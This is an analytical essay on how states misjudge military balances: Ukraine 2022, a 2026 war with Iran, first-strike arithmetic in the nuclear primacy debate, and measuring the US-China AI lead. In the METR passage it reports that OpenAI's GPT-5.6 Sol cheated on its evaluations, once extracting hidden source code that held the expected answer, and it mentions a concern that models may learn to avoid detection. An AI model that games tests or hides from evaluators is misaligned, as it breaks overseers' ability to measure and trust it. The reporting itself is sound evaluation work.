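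The same secrecy explains why Ukraine misjudged the threat. Its intelligence services learned from intercepted messages that the Russian troops north of Kyiv did not expect to go to war. The troops were mistaken, but the services concluded from their messages that this force was a diversion, and Ukraine kept about half its manoeuvre forces in the Donbas.

Russian commanders were also poor judges of how the war was going. In the first two days they struck about 75 per cent of Ukraine's fixed air-defence sites but only about 10 per cent of the mobile ones. They tended to assume that their strikes had succeeded, so their aircraft flew without radar-jamming equipment. Ukrainians later photographed their damaged hangars, printed the pictures on sheets and sheltered aircraft underneath, and Russian analysts kept recording the sites as destroyed.

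Russia had a real lead in weapons and imagined that this would be enough to decide the war in ten days. Zabrodskyi and colleagues think Russia's plan could have succeeded if it had been carried out competently, and that it came closer to success than most people realise. In southern Ukraine, Russian troops quickly took and held territory without popular support.

### Counting weapons and judging armies

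Western governments had warned Ukraine that Russia would invade and that Kyiv would be the main target, but Western observers were not good at forecasting the result. Jack Watling, one of the RUSI researchers, had expected Russia to get bogged down in city fighting, but also to cut Kyiv off from the west and force Ukrainian troops out of the Donbas after about ten days. He later wrote that all of this was wrong to some degree. He and his colleagues found that the Russian army was much less competent than many observers in Russia and abroad had expected.

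Satellite images can show tanks gathering near a border, but not whether a commander has explained the plan to his officers. CSIS's *Russia’s Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* attributes the Russian failure partly to poor planning, supply problems and low readiness, which a count of tanks would not reveal.

Small errors about such things also multiply. Suppose that an army's strength is its number of tanks multiplied by the shares that are in working order, have enough fuel and ammunition, arrive where they should, and have capable crews. An analyst who puts each share at 90 per cent will conclude that about 66 per cent of the tanks will be effective. If each share is really 60 per cent, only about 13 per cent will be, and the analyst will have overestimated the army's strength by a factor of about five, even with a correct count of its tanks.

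The war in Ukraine shows that an accurate count of weapons may be a poor guide to firepower. At the start, Russia had 2,433 artillery guns to Ukraine's 1,176, and about twice as many rocket launchers. Yet the two sides were roughly equal in artillery fire for the first six weeks. Then Ukraine began to run out of ammunition, and by June Russia was firing ten times as much. A count of guns in February would therefore have overstated Russia's advantage in March and greatly understated it by June.

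### The war with Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their intelligence was good enough for the opening strikes to kill the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*, which relies heavily on leaks to the press, says the Trump administration believed that killing Iran's leaders would probably bring a quick victory. American intelligence agencies were more pessimistic. *U.S. intel assessment* (Price and Jalonick, 2026) cites two unnamed people who said that the National Intelligence Council had judged in February that neither limited strikes nor a long campaign was likely to put a new government in power. In May the CIA concluded that Iran could survive an American naval blockade for at least three to four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months*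 (2026). As of late July the Iranian government had neither collapsed nor given in, and it was still firing missiles at several countries, according to Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026). Ewers and Tabatabai, in *How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy*, write that American experts had also misjudged Iran, expecting more from its allied militias and not expecting it to attack all six Gulf Arab states on the first day.

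### What a state learns by using its advantage

After a victory, a government that had not recognized its advantage can wrongly assume it has one over its next opponent. After 1991 the United States used the Gulf War to judge how large its forces should be, how valuable new weapons were and how many casualties it would accept. Biddle warned that forces big enough to beat Iraq with few losses might be dangerously small against a more skilled enemy.

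Something like this may have happened before the war with Iran. Ewers and Tabatabai suggest that the Trump administration may have expected a repeat of the twelve-day war of June 2025, when Iran's response was limited. According to RUSI, the easy capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, also raised expectations. Chatham House argues that Iran had deliberately held back in 2024 and 2025 and used those exchanges to study American and Israeli missile defences. But restraint can easily look like strategy in hindsight, and Iran may simply have been cautious. Either way, Iran could have learned from the earlier fighting, so its enemies could not assume that it would fight the same way again.

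A state can learn from war what happens when it acts, but only against one opponent at one time, and only after its government has decided to take the risk. In 1991 the coalition limited that risk by bombing Iraq for weeks before it sent in ground troops. It could have stopped if the bombing had gone badly, but a government planning a disarming nuclear strike cannot try out part of the attack first.

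## Calculating a disarming nuclear strike, 2006 to the present

No government can rehearse a disarming strike on a real enemy, but anyone with a target list and some published data on missiles can calculate how one might go. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press did this for a surprise attack on Russia. They concluded that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia and China in a first strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the other.

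If they were right, the United States was close to overcoming the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone could repeat their arithmetic, but several of their assumptions were about facts that only the American and Russian governments could know, and some were about facts that neither knew.

### From one warhead to 200 targets

The arithmetic begins with one warhead and one hardened target, such as a missile silo. Let R be the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the target. Let C be the circular error probable, the distance from the aiming point within which half the warheads land. The standard formula in the open literature for the chance that a working warhead destroys the target is

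K = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

If R and C are equal, K is one half. If the lethal radius R is 200 metres and the circular error C is 100 metres, then (R/C)² is 4 and K is 1 − 1/16, or about 94 per cent. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the weapon's explosive power, so K depends much more on accuracy than on explosive power.

Some missiles fail. If r is the chance that a warhead arrives and explodes properly, one warhead destroys the target with probability rK. If failures are independent, n warheads destroy it with probability

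1 − (1 − rK)^n

If r is 80 per cent, rK in the example is 75 per cent, and three warheads raise the chance of destroying the target to 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent. War planners therefore assign several weapons to an important target. Blair and Chen (2006) report in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* that the American war plan in 1991 aimed 69 warheads at a single radar site north of Moscow, because planners thought it was hard to damage and had its own interceptor missiles.

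Small chances of failure add up over a whole arsenal. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 200 targets and has a 98 per cent chance against each. On average, four will survive (200 × 0.02). The chance that none survives is 0.98 to the 200th power, or about 1.8 per cent. Even a 50 per cent chance of destroying them all would require a chance of about 99.65 per cent against each target. According to Blair and Chen, American planners in the Cold War aimed to destroy only 80 per cent of Soviet targets on average, which would leave 40 out of 200.

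### When failures are not independent

The figure of 1.8 per cent holds only if each target's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that the 20 per cent unreliability in the example comes from a single design fault, so that there is a 20 per cent chance that no warhead explodes and an 80 per cent chance that they all do. If they all explode, three warheads on each of 200 silos give the attacker about a 95 per cent chance of destroying every silo. Its overall chance of doing so is therefore 0.8 × 0.95, or about 76 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent if the warheads failed independently.

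But the average number of surviving silos also rises, from 3 to 40, because the attacker now has a one-in-five chance of destroying nothing. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would greatly underestimate the chance of a perfect attack and overlook the risk of total failure. Which mistake matters more depends on whether the attacker could tolerate three surviving silos.

Errors in the target list are harder to deal with, because extra warheads do not help. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has a launcher the attacker does not know about, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however good the missiles are. A government can estimate its missiles' reliability from test flights, but it has no comparable way to measure how many launchers it has failed to find.

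### The attack on Russia

Lieber and Press modelled an attack with 2,890 nuclear weapons on 799 Russian targets, between three and four per target. These totals appear in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters in which three scholars criticised the model and Lieber and Press replied. In the model, the attack caught Russia at its ordinary peacetime readiness, with its submarines in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. The United States had secretly prepared almost all of its forces, and Russia could not launch anything before the first warheads landed.

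On these assumptions, none of Russia's long-range nuclear forces survived. Lieber and Press repeated the calculation assuming that American weapons were less reliable and up to 20 per cent less accurate in wartime. They thought an attack on Russian forces already on alert would still probably fail, and that only a surprise attack had a reasonable chance of success.

Blair and Chen thought the accuracy test was too lenient. Published estimates of missile accuracy differ by 30 per cent or more, and the ones Lieber and Press used were among the more optimistic. If those estimates were too optimistic and accuracy also got worse in wartime, the real error might be 40 to 50 per cent larger than the starting figure. In the example above, with 200 silos and three warheads on each, a 20 per cent increase in the circular error raises the average number of surviving silos from about 3 to about 6, and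 a 50 per cent increase raises it to about 16. The American government has better data on accuracy than any outside scholar because it runs the test flights, but it has never fired these missiles in a nuclear war.

Lieber and Press had also pointed out that Russia had 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. The Russian physicist and arms analyst Pavel Podvig replied in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that the United States had also halved its intercontinental missiles since 1990 and cut its missile submarines by 58 per cent, so the reductions were a sign of disarmament rather than decay. Lieber and Press answered in the comments below his post that the smaller American force was in many ways deadlier and had far fewer targets to hit.

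Equal cuts to both sides' forces can make a disarming strike more feasible. If both sides halve their forces, the attacker still has as many warheads for each target but has fewer targets to destroy. With a 98 per cent chance of destroying each target, the chance of destroying all of them is 1.8 per cent for 200 targets and about 13 per cent for 100.

### Minutes of warning and days of preparation

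The model also depends on Russia being unable to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles as soon as satellites and radars detect an attack. Both superpowers could do this by the 1980s because land-based missiles took almost half an hour to arrive. Missiles launched from submarines could arrive sooner but were not accurate and powerful enough to destroy silos. Blair and Chen write that this changed in 1992, when the United States began deploying submarine missiles that could destroy them.

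They therefore agreed with Lieber and Press that Russia would probably be too slow. But they estimated the American margin at a few seconds to a few minutes, and thought an American leader would be foolhardy to count on it. A scholar estimating the most likely outcome can reasonably assume that Russia would lose the race, but a president would have to consider what would happen if Russia won it by thirty seconds.

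Lieber and Press also thought that gaps in Russia's radar coverage might leave its leaders unaware of the attack until the first explosions. Podvig replied that missiles from the Pacific could pass through the eastern gap undetected only on carefully chosen paths to a few targets. The United States would need to destroy other targets too, and Russia would detect the missiles aimed at those.

The target country might detect the preparations much earlier. American bombers carried no nuclear weapons in peacetime. According to Blair and Chen, the first of them would need at least 12 hours to get ready, and most of the force would need about 72. Ground crews would have to bring weapons out of storage, tanker aircraft would have to move to refuelling positions, and submarines would have to reach their firing areas. If the United States left out the bombers to preserve surprise, it would attack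 with fewer weapons.

The political scientist James Wirtz, one of the letter-writers, pointed out that the United States would seldom have both a motive and an opportunity to strike. Russia's forces might be vulnerable in peacetime, but no American president would then have a reason to attack them. In a crisis severe enough to give a president a reason, Wirtz expected both sides to alert their forces, and Russia could protect itself by sending a few submarines to sea and a few mobile missiles into the forests.

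Lieber and Press replied that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia, which Germany had surprised in June 1941, was especially unlikely to. They also doubted that dispersal would keep working, because Russian submarine crews were losing their skills and American sensors were improving. But they conceded that dispersal would reduce Russia's vulnerability for the time being. Any advantage the United States had in 2006 would therefore probably have disappeared within hours or days of Russia becoming alarmed.

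### The missiles that might not be at home

Russia had 291 SS-25 mobile missiles, which can drive out of their 40 garrisons and hide. In one version of the model, all of them were in garrison. In the other, about nine were in the field, but American satellites had found them. People with access to intelligence had told Blair and Chen that Russia usually had at least one regiment of nine missiles in the field, often two and occasionally three. Podvig thought very little was known about patrols, but cited evidence that Russia was supposed to keep no more than a quarter of its mobile missiles in the field in peacetime. He suspected that the true share had fallen below this, but thought it a stretch to assume it was zero.

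In their reply to Podvig, Lieber and Press said they relied on interviews with a few experts, who had suggested that there were times when no mobile missile was on patrol. There may well have been such times, but an attacker would need to identify one far enough ahead to prepare thousands of weapons. Unless a satellite had photographed a missile leaving, its garrison of closed sheds would look much the same from above as if the missile were still there.

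The evidence on submarines favours Lieber and Press more. Russian missile submarines made only three patrols in 2005. In the 1980s, their patrols typically lasted 78 days. If the 2005 patrols were as long, Russia had no missile submarine on patrol for at least 131 days that year. Submarines are also easy to count in port. Even so, Blair and Chen found too little evidence to assume that a submarine at sea would certainly be sunk. They concluded that between a handful and a few tens of mobile weapons would survive.

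They thought the only plausible way to leave Russia with no nuclear weapons it could use was to kill its leaders and destroy its communications before it could order a launch. Lieber and Press had left such an attack out of their model. Its success would depend partly on Perimetr, a Soviet system for sending launch orders by rocket over the missile fields. Podvig's readers disagreed about whether Perimetr could order retaliation automatically if the leadership was dead. Podvig thought it was basically a communication system and that the automatic version had never entered service. An attacker planning to kill Russia's leaders would need to be sure that Podvig was right.

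### How many survivors are enough

If ten Russian warheads did survive, whether the United States still had a useful advantage would depend on how much damage its leaders would risk. Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter, because he could hardly imagine an attack on vital American interests serious enough to justify losing a major city. Wirtz thought even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter almost anyone. He cited an older estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many people as possible, would kill between 25 and 66 million Americans.

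Lieber and Press thought this was too optimistic about leaders. Germany in 1914 and 1941, and Japan in 1941, had all risked far more than one city. In the 1950s, the United States planned to respond to an imminent Soviet invasion of Europe with an enormous nuclear attack on the whole Communist bloc, although American leaders were never certain they would escape retaliation. The United States gave up this plan only when it expected to lose several of its cities.

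Their examples are weaker than they first appear. The German and Japanese governments took enormous risks but did not expect to lose what they lost, so these cases may show bad forecasting more than a willingness to accept known losses. The American plan of the 1950s is a better example, because it involved nuclear weapons and the leaders knew what those could do. But the plan was for use when Europe was about to be invaded, so it does not show that the same leaders would have attacked when they could have had peace. As in the Berlin crisis, the risk a government will accept depends heavily on what it expects to happen if it waits.

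Wirtz also noted that the model covered only Russia's long-range forces and left out hundreds of shorter-range nuclear weapons that could reach American bases and allies. He thought millions of people in Europe and Japan might die even if no Russian warhead reached the United States. So even a completely successful strike in the model would have left the United States well short of world domination.

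Blair and Chen argued that soon after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, when patrols fell sharply, Russia's forces were already about as vulnerable as in 2006. If Lieber and Press were right about 2006, the United States had by then been able to disarm Russia for more than a decade. In that time it had not considered a preventive strike, and neither Russia nor China had behaved as if it expected one. Blair and Chen concluded that primacy was of no practical use. The same history is also compatible with the United States having had an advantage that it did not know about and so did not try to exploit.

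### Better eyes

Eleven years later, in *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued more generally that technology was making it harder for every nuclear state to hide and protect its arsenal. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. In a talk with the same title, Lieber said that states had always relied on hardening and concealment to protect their arsenals. More accurate weapons had made hardening less effective, and what he called a revolution in remote sensing had made concealment harder.

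Sensing matters because the area where a mobile launcher could be grows quickly after its last sighting. Suppose a launcher can travel at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction and a warhead can destroy it from 3 kilometres away. An hour after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, and an attacker would need at least 277 warheads to cover it. After 15 minutes, the area is about 490 square kilometres and would take at least 17 warheads. After 5 minutes, it is about 55 square kilometres, and 2 warheads may be nearly enough.

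A satellite network that takes images every few minutes is far more useful to an attacker than one that takes them every hour, and AI that searches the images faster would also help. But a submarine-launched missile takes about 15 minutes to arrive, and mobile launchers can move in that time. Even an attacker that knew where every launcher was at the moment of firing would need many warheads for each one, unless it could correct the missiles' aim in flight or strike while the launchers were stationary.

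The weakness of the 2017 argument is that the people hiding the weapons also get better technology, as critics pointed out in a letter to the editor on the American Physical Society's website. The critics expected electronic attacks on sensor networks and better anti-satellite weapons. They were not persuaded that the side searching for weapons would gain the advantage, because Lieber and Press had not compared the two sides' progress. Blair and Chen had made a similar argument in 2006. They found little public evidence that the United States could see missiles hidden in Russian forests, and thought simple countermeasures would defeat new sensors.

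Yet the US Navy kept its success in tracking Soviet submarines secret, so a lack of published breakthroughs in 2006 or 2017 is weak evidence that there were none. An outside scholar therefore cannot settle whether hiders or seekers have the advantage. A government can answer only half of the question, because it knows its own sensors but not the other side's decoys.

### Deterrence by doubt

China was at a much greater disadvantage than Russia. In 2007 Sauer estimated that it had 80 to 130 nuclear weapons, only 30 of which could reach another continent. Lieber and Press thought that even putting these weapons on alert would do little to protect them, because China did not yet have enough mobile missiles with the range to reach most of the United States.

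In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020), a political scientist at Renmin University in Beijing, used his own model to simulate a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured". This is close to what Lieber and Press had claimed about China in 2006, but Wu drew a different lesson, that China needs very little certainty of retaliation to feel that it can deter an attack.

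Wu's explanation, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, is what he calls "first strike uncertainty": China tries to keep an attacker from being confident of destroying its whole arsenal, rather than to guarantee that it could retaliate. A rough calculation shows how both sides can be in doubt at once. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 30 missiles, and the chances are independent, it has about a 74 per cent chance of destroying them all. China could not rely on retaliating, since it would probably have no missiles left. But the attacker would still face about a one-in-four chance of being hit, which is far too high for a government that needs 99 per cent confidence before it attacks.

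Wu argues that the doubt has to be above some threshold to deter, and he takes as proof the Soviet Union's 1969 threat to attack China with nuclear weapons. The case is good evidence that a very weak arsenal does not prevent threats, but it is less clear what it shows about attacks, since the Soviet Union did not carry out the threat. In Wu's account, the two superpowers began to believe that China could retaliate in the mid-1970s, when it had deployed an intermediate-range missile called the DF-3. China's own leaders were not confident until the mid-1980s, so for about ten years the superpowers seem to have had more confidence in China's deterrent than its leaders did.

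Blair and Chen give further reasons for Chinese calm. Mao Zedong believed that China was too large and its terrain too difficult for any country to conquer, with or without nuclear weapons. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and planned a delayed, limited retaliation against an enemy's soft targets. According to Blair and Chen, China's leaders thought nuclear superiority could not be turned into real coercive power. If they really believed this, an American government with a large calculated advantage could have found that threatening to use it had no effect.

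### The rival builds more

Lieber and Press forecast China's nuclear build-up better than their critics did. In their 2007 reply, they wrote that assuming the United States could keep improving its ability to attack nuclear forces without provoking a Chinese build-up would take a considerable leap of faith. Sauer had expected no significant response. CNAS (2022) put the Chinese stockpile at 350 warheads in 2021 and projected between 620 and 1,250 by 2030. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to have about 700 deliverable warheads within a few years and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035.

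China has also been building large fields of missile silos, which are easy to see from space but use up an attacker's warheads. In the earlier example, an attacker with 600 warheads could aim three at each of 200 silos, and about 3 silos would survive on average. If the defender digs another 100 silos, the attacker has only two warheads for each, the chance of destroying a given silo falls from 98 to 94 per cent, and about 19 survive. Even if some of the new silos are empty, the attacker has to attack them all unless it can tell which ones.

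It is harder to say how far American capabilities caused the build-up. Cunningham and Fravel had warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that these capabilities might put strong pressure on China to expand its forces. In *China and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Talmadge thought China's efforts so far were mostly meant to make its weapons more likely to survive. American policy gave China grounds for worry, since the United States had long avoided saying whether it accepted that the two countries were mutually vulnerable. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who thought something must be seriously wrong if Washington could not answer so simple a question. But CNAS linked the arsenal's future size to China's nuclear strategy and wider international ambitions, and 1,500 warheads could serve purposes besides surviving an attack.

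President Vladimir Putin responded by promising to spend more on defence, and other officials called for faster production of new missiles. But Safranchuk (2006) found that several Russian commentators, including conservative ones, dismissed the idea of American primacy. Russians who knew the state of their forces would have had reason to dismiss it even if it was correct.

According to Blair and Chen, Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that a decisive American advantage might last a decade or more. This may have been roughly right for China, although by 2010 China's arsenal was already hard enough to find and destroy that the outcome of a strike was uncertain in Wu's (2019) model. Given China's economic and technical capacity, Wu thought it highly unlikely that the United States could ever again reduce the Chinese deterrent below its 2010 level. If he is right, the United States had its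 best chance of disarming China before the build-up, when it had no reason to do so.

A rival can also cancel a calculated advantage without building anything. Cunningham and Fravel thought American pressure might lead China to abandon its policy of retaliating only after it has been hit, and to launch on warning instead. A strike that destroys 98 per cent of silos achieves little if the missiles have already been launched. Launching on warning would make China safer from a deliberate attack, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

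## Measuring the American lead over China in AI, 2025 and 2026

People who compare American and Chinese AI usually give both countries' models the same tests and express the difference in months, because AI has no unit comparable to the warheads and silos that analysts could count when calculating a nuclear strike. Most estimates from 2026 put the United States between four and nine months ahead. A lead that short is hard to measure because the uncertainty in the tests can be as large as the lead.

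### What Americans know about their own models

A government has to learn much about its own side's strength in AI from private companies. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading companies understand the technology better than the officials who regulate them, so the government could be unprepared for a dramatic breakthrough. But the companies and their testers also have trouble measuring the models.

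In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need for each. Models generally do worse on longer tasks, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

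GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
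| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, but a government interested in hacking might care a good deal that a model can break into the system testing it.

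If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months. The uncertainty about this one American model would then be at least twice as long as most estimates of the American lead. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the new model was roughly level, on METR's usual rule, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

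METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of this review, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on confidential information. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection.

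### Published estimates of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. It has used this score to compare Chinese models with American ones since 2023. In May 2026 Epoch AI's Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used it to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so commentators often treat the gap between open and closed models as the same as the gap between China and America.

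Two government bodies do their own testing. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems. In the spring of 2026, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

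Other estimates are less formal. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports one by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence based his estimate on scores from a single public leaderboard, LiveBench.

| Estimate | Period or date | Comparison | Size of the gap |
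|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| David Sacks | June 2026 | China and the United States | 6 to 9 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
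| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | Scores on LiveBench | 3 per cent |

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leading model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, so a model could count as level while probably being worse. When they instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew from four months to six.

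The choice of tests affects the measured lead even more. On the results DeepSeek published, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, both scored 96 per cent on a mathematics competition from 2024. But on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro scored 44 per cent. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it did not select them on the basis of V4 Pro's poor results.

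CAISI combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then puts abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

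Developers can prepare their models for public benchmarks. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about a Chinese model, reports that many AI companies buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. A model trained this way may improve faster on the benchmark than at the work the benchmark is meant to measure. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

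Private tests can err in the other direction. Testers who want to keep their questions secret may run a Chinese model through an outside hosting company, and poor hosting can lower its score. CAISI checked for this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results on its own system. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not used special methods to improve their performance.

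Bloomberg's 3 per cent is the hardest figure to interpret. It is the gap on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Models with very different abilities can get similar scores if a test is too easy to separate them. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro were six points apart on a well-known science test but 34 points apart on the private programming test. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the open models about seven months behind at interpreting photographs of furniture assembly.

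Estimates of the gap also depend on when they are made. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because other companies had released better models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Suppose China releases a model every four months, and each one matches an American model that is four months old. The gap is then four months on the day of each release and grows to almost eight before the next. It averages six months, but people pay most attention when a new Chinese model comes out, which is when the gap is smallest.

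All the estimates in months give the age of the American model that a Chinese model has matched, but a government judging how long its lead will last needs to know when China will match today's best American model. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. But in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its four-month figure did not predict whether open models would repeat those advances.

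### The models nobody outside has tested

Public comparisons leave out most unreleased models. Edwards and Emberson point out that the leading American companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true gap may be larger than the published one. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not publicly available, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

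Suppose American companies' public models are seven months ahead of Chinese companies' public models. If the American companies also have unreleased models four months ahead of their public ones, and the Chinese companies have none, the true lead is eleven months. If only the Chinese companies have unreleased models that far ahead of their public ones, the true American lead is three months.

The American government can learn about unreleased American models by asking the companies that build them, provided it stays on good terms with them. It has not always done so. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government needs intelligence gathering to learn about unreleased Chinese models.

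### What intelligence agencies can add

CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, on rented American chips, whereas during the Cold War the CIA had to judge Soviet missiles from photographs and indirect evidence. American analysts have this advantage only with models that Chinese companies choose to release, and the companies could stop releasing them.

Intelligence agencies can also estimate China's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Segal writes that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15 per cent. Analysts could refine such figures with sales records, investigations of smugglers, satellite photographs of data centres and measurements of their power use. For example, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts holds between 50,000 and about 67,000 chips if each chip needs between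 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, including cooling.

That number would still leave out a great deal, including how much chips differ in speed. A forthcoming Huawei chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second and a new Nvidia one can do 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some chips reach China illegally, and a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that DeepSeek had relied at least partly on restricted American chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, which photographs of China would not show.

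Even a perfect count would not measure the quality of the models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an American model from July 2025, took about 86 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, yet the two have almost the same overall score. Epoch AI labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is ten times too high, the Chinese company needed far less computation to reach the same level half a year later. An analyst who judged Kimi K2.5 by its training computation would have badly underestimated it. In the late 1950s, American analysts made the opposite mistake, overestimating the Soviet missile force because they judged it by what Soviet factories could produce.

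Spies and intercepted messages could reveal more about an unreleased model, such as internal test results or a failed training run. But the agency would have only the company's own opinion of its model, which can be very uncertain, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows. People inside an organisation can also be wrong, as the Russian soldiers north of Kyiv were about their own orders. A stolen copy of the model would be the best evidence, because American testers could run it themselves.

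Little of this work is public. In its annual threat assessment, published on 18 March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and concluded that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. This description ranks China above every other rival but does not measure how far it trails the United States.

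The best-known surprise so far came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which was cheaper than American models of similar ability, and stock markets around the world fell. DeepSeek had published V3, the model on which it built R1, on 26 December 2024, so anyone could have downloaded and tested V3 before the markets reacted. The surprise therefore resulted more from inattention than from a failure to collect intelligence.

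Surprises can also make a rival look stronger than it is. When GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, admirers in Silicon Valley praised it for working independently as well as models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In AISI's narrower tests, it matched the older Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and the even older Opus 4.5 on long attacks.

### Hacking as a test of the lead

Hacking tests come closest of any in the AI contest to showing what would happen if a state acted. AISI has built a simulated company network with about 20 computers. To take it over, an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

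*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from July for this network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI also tested how well models could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

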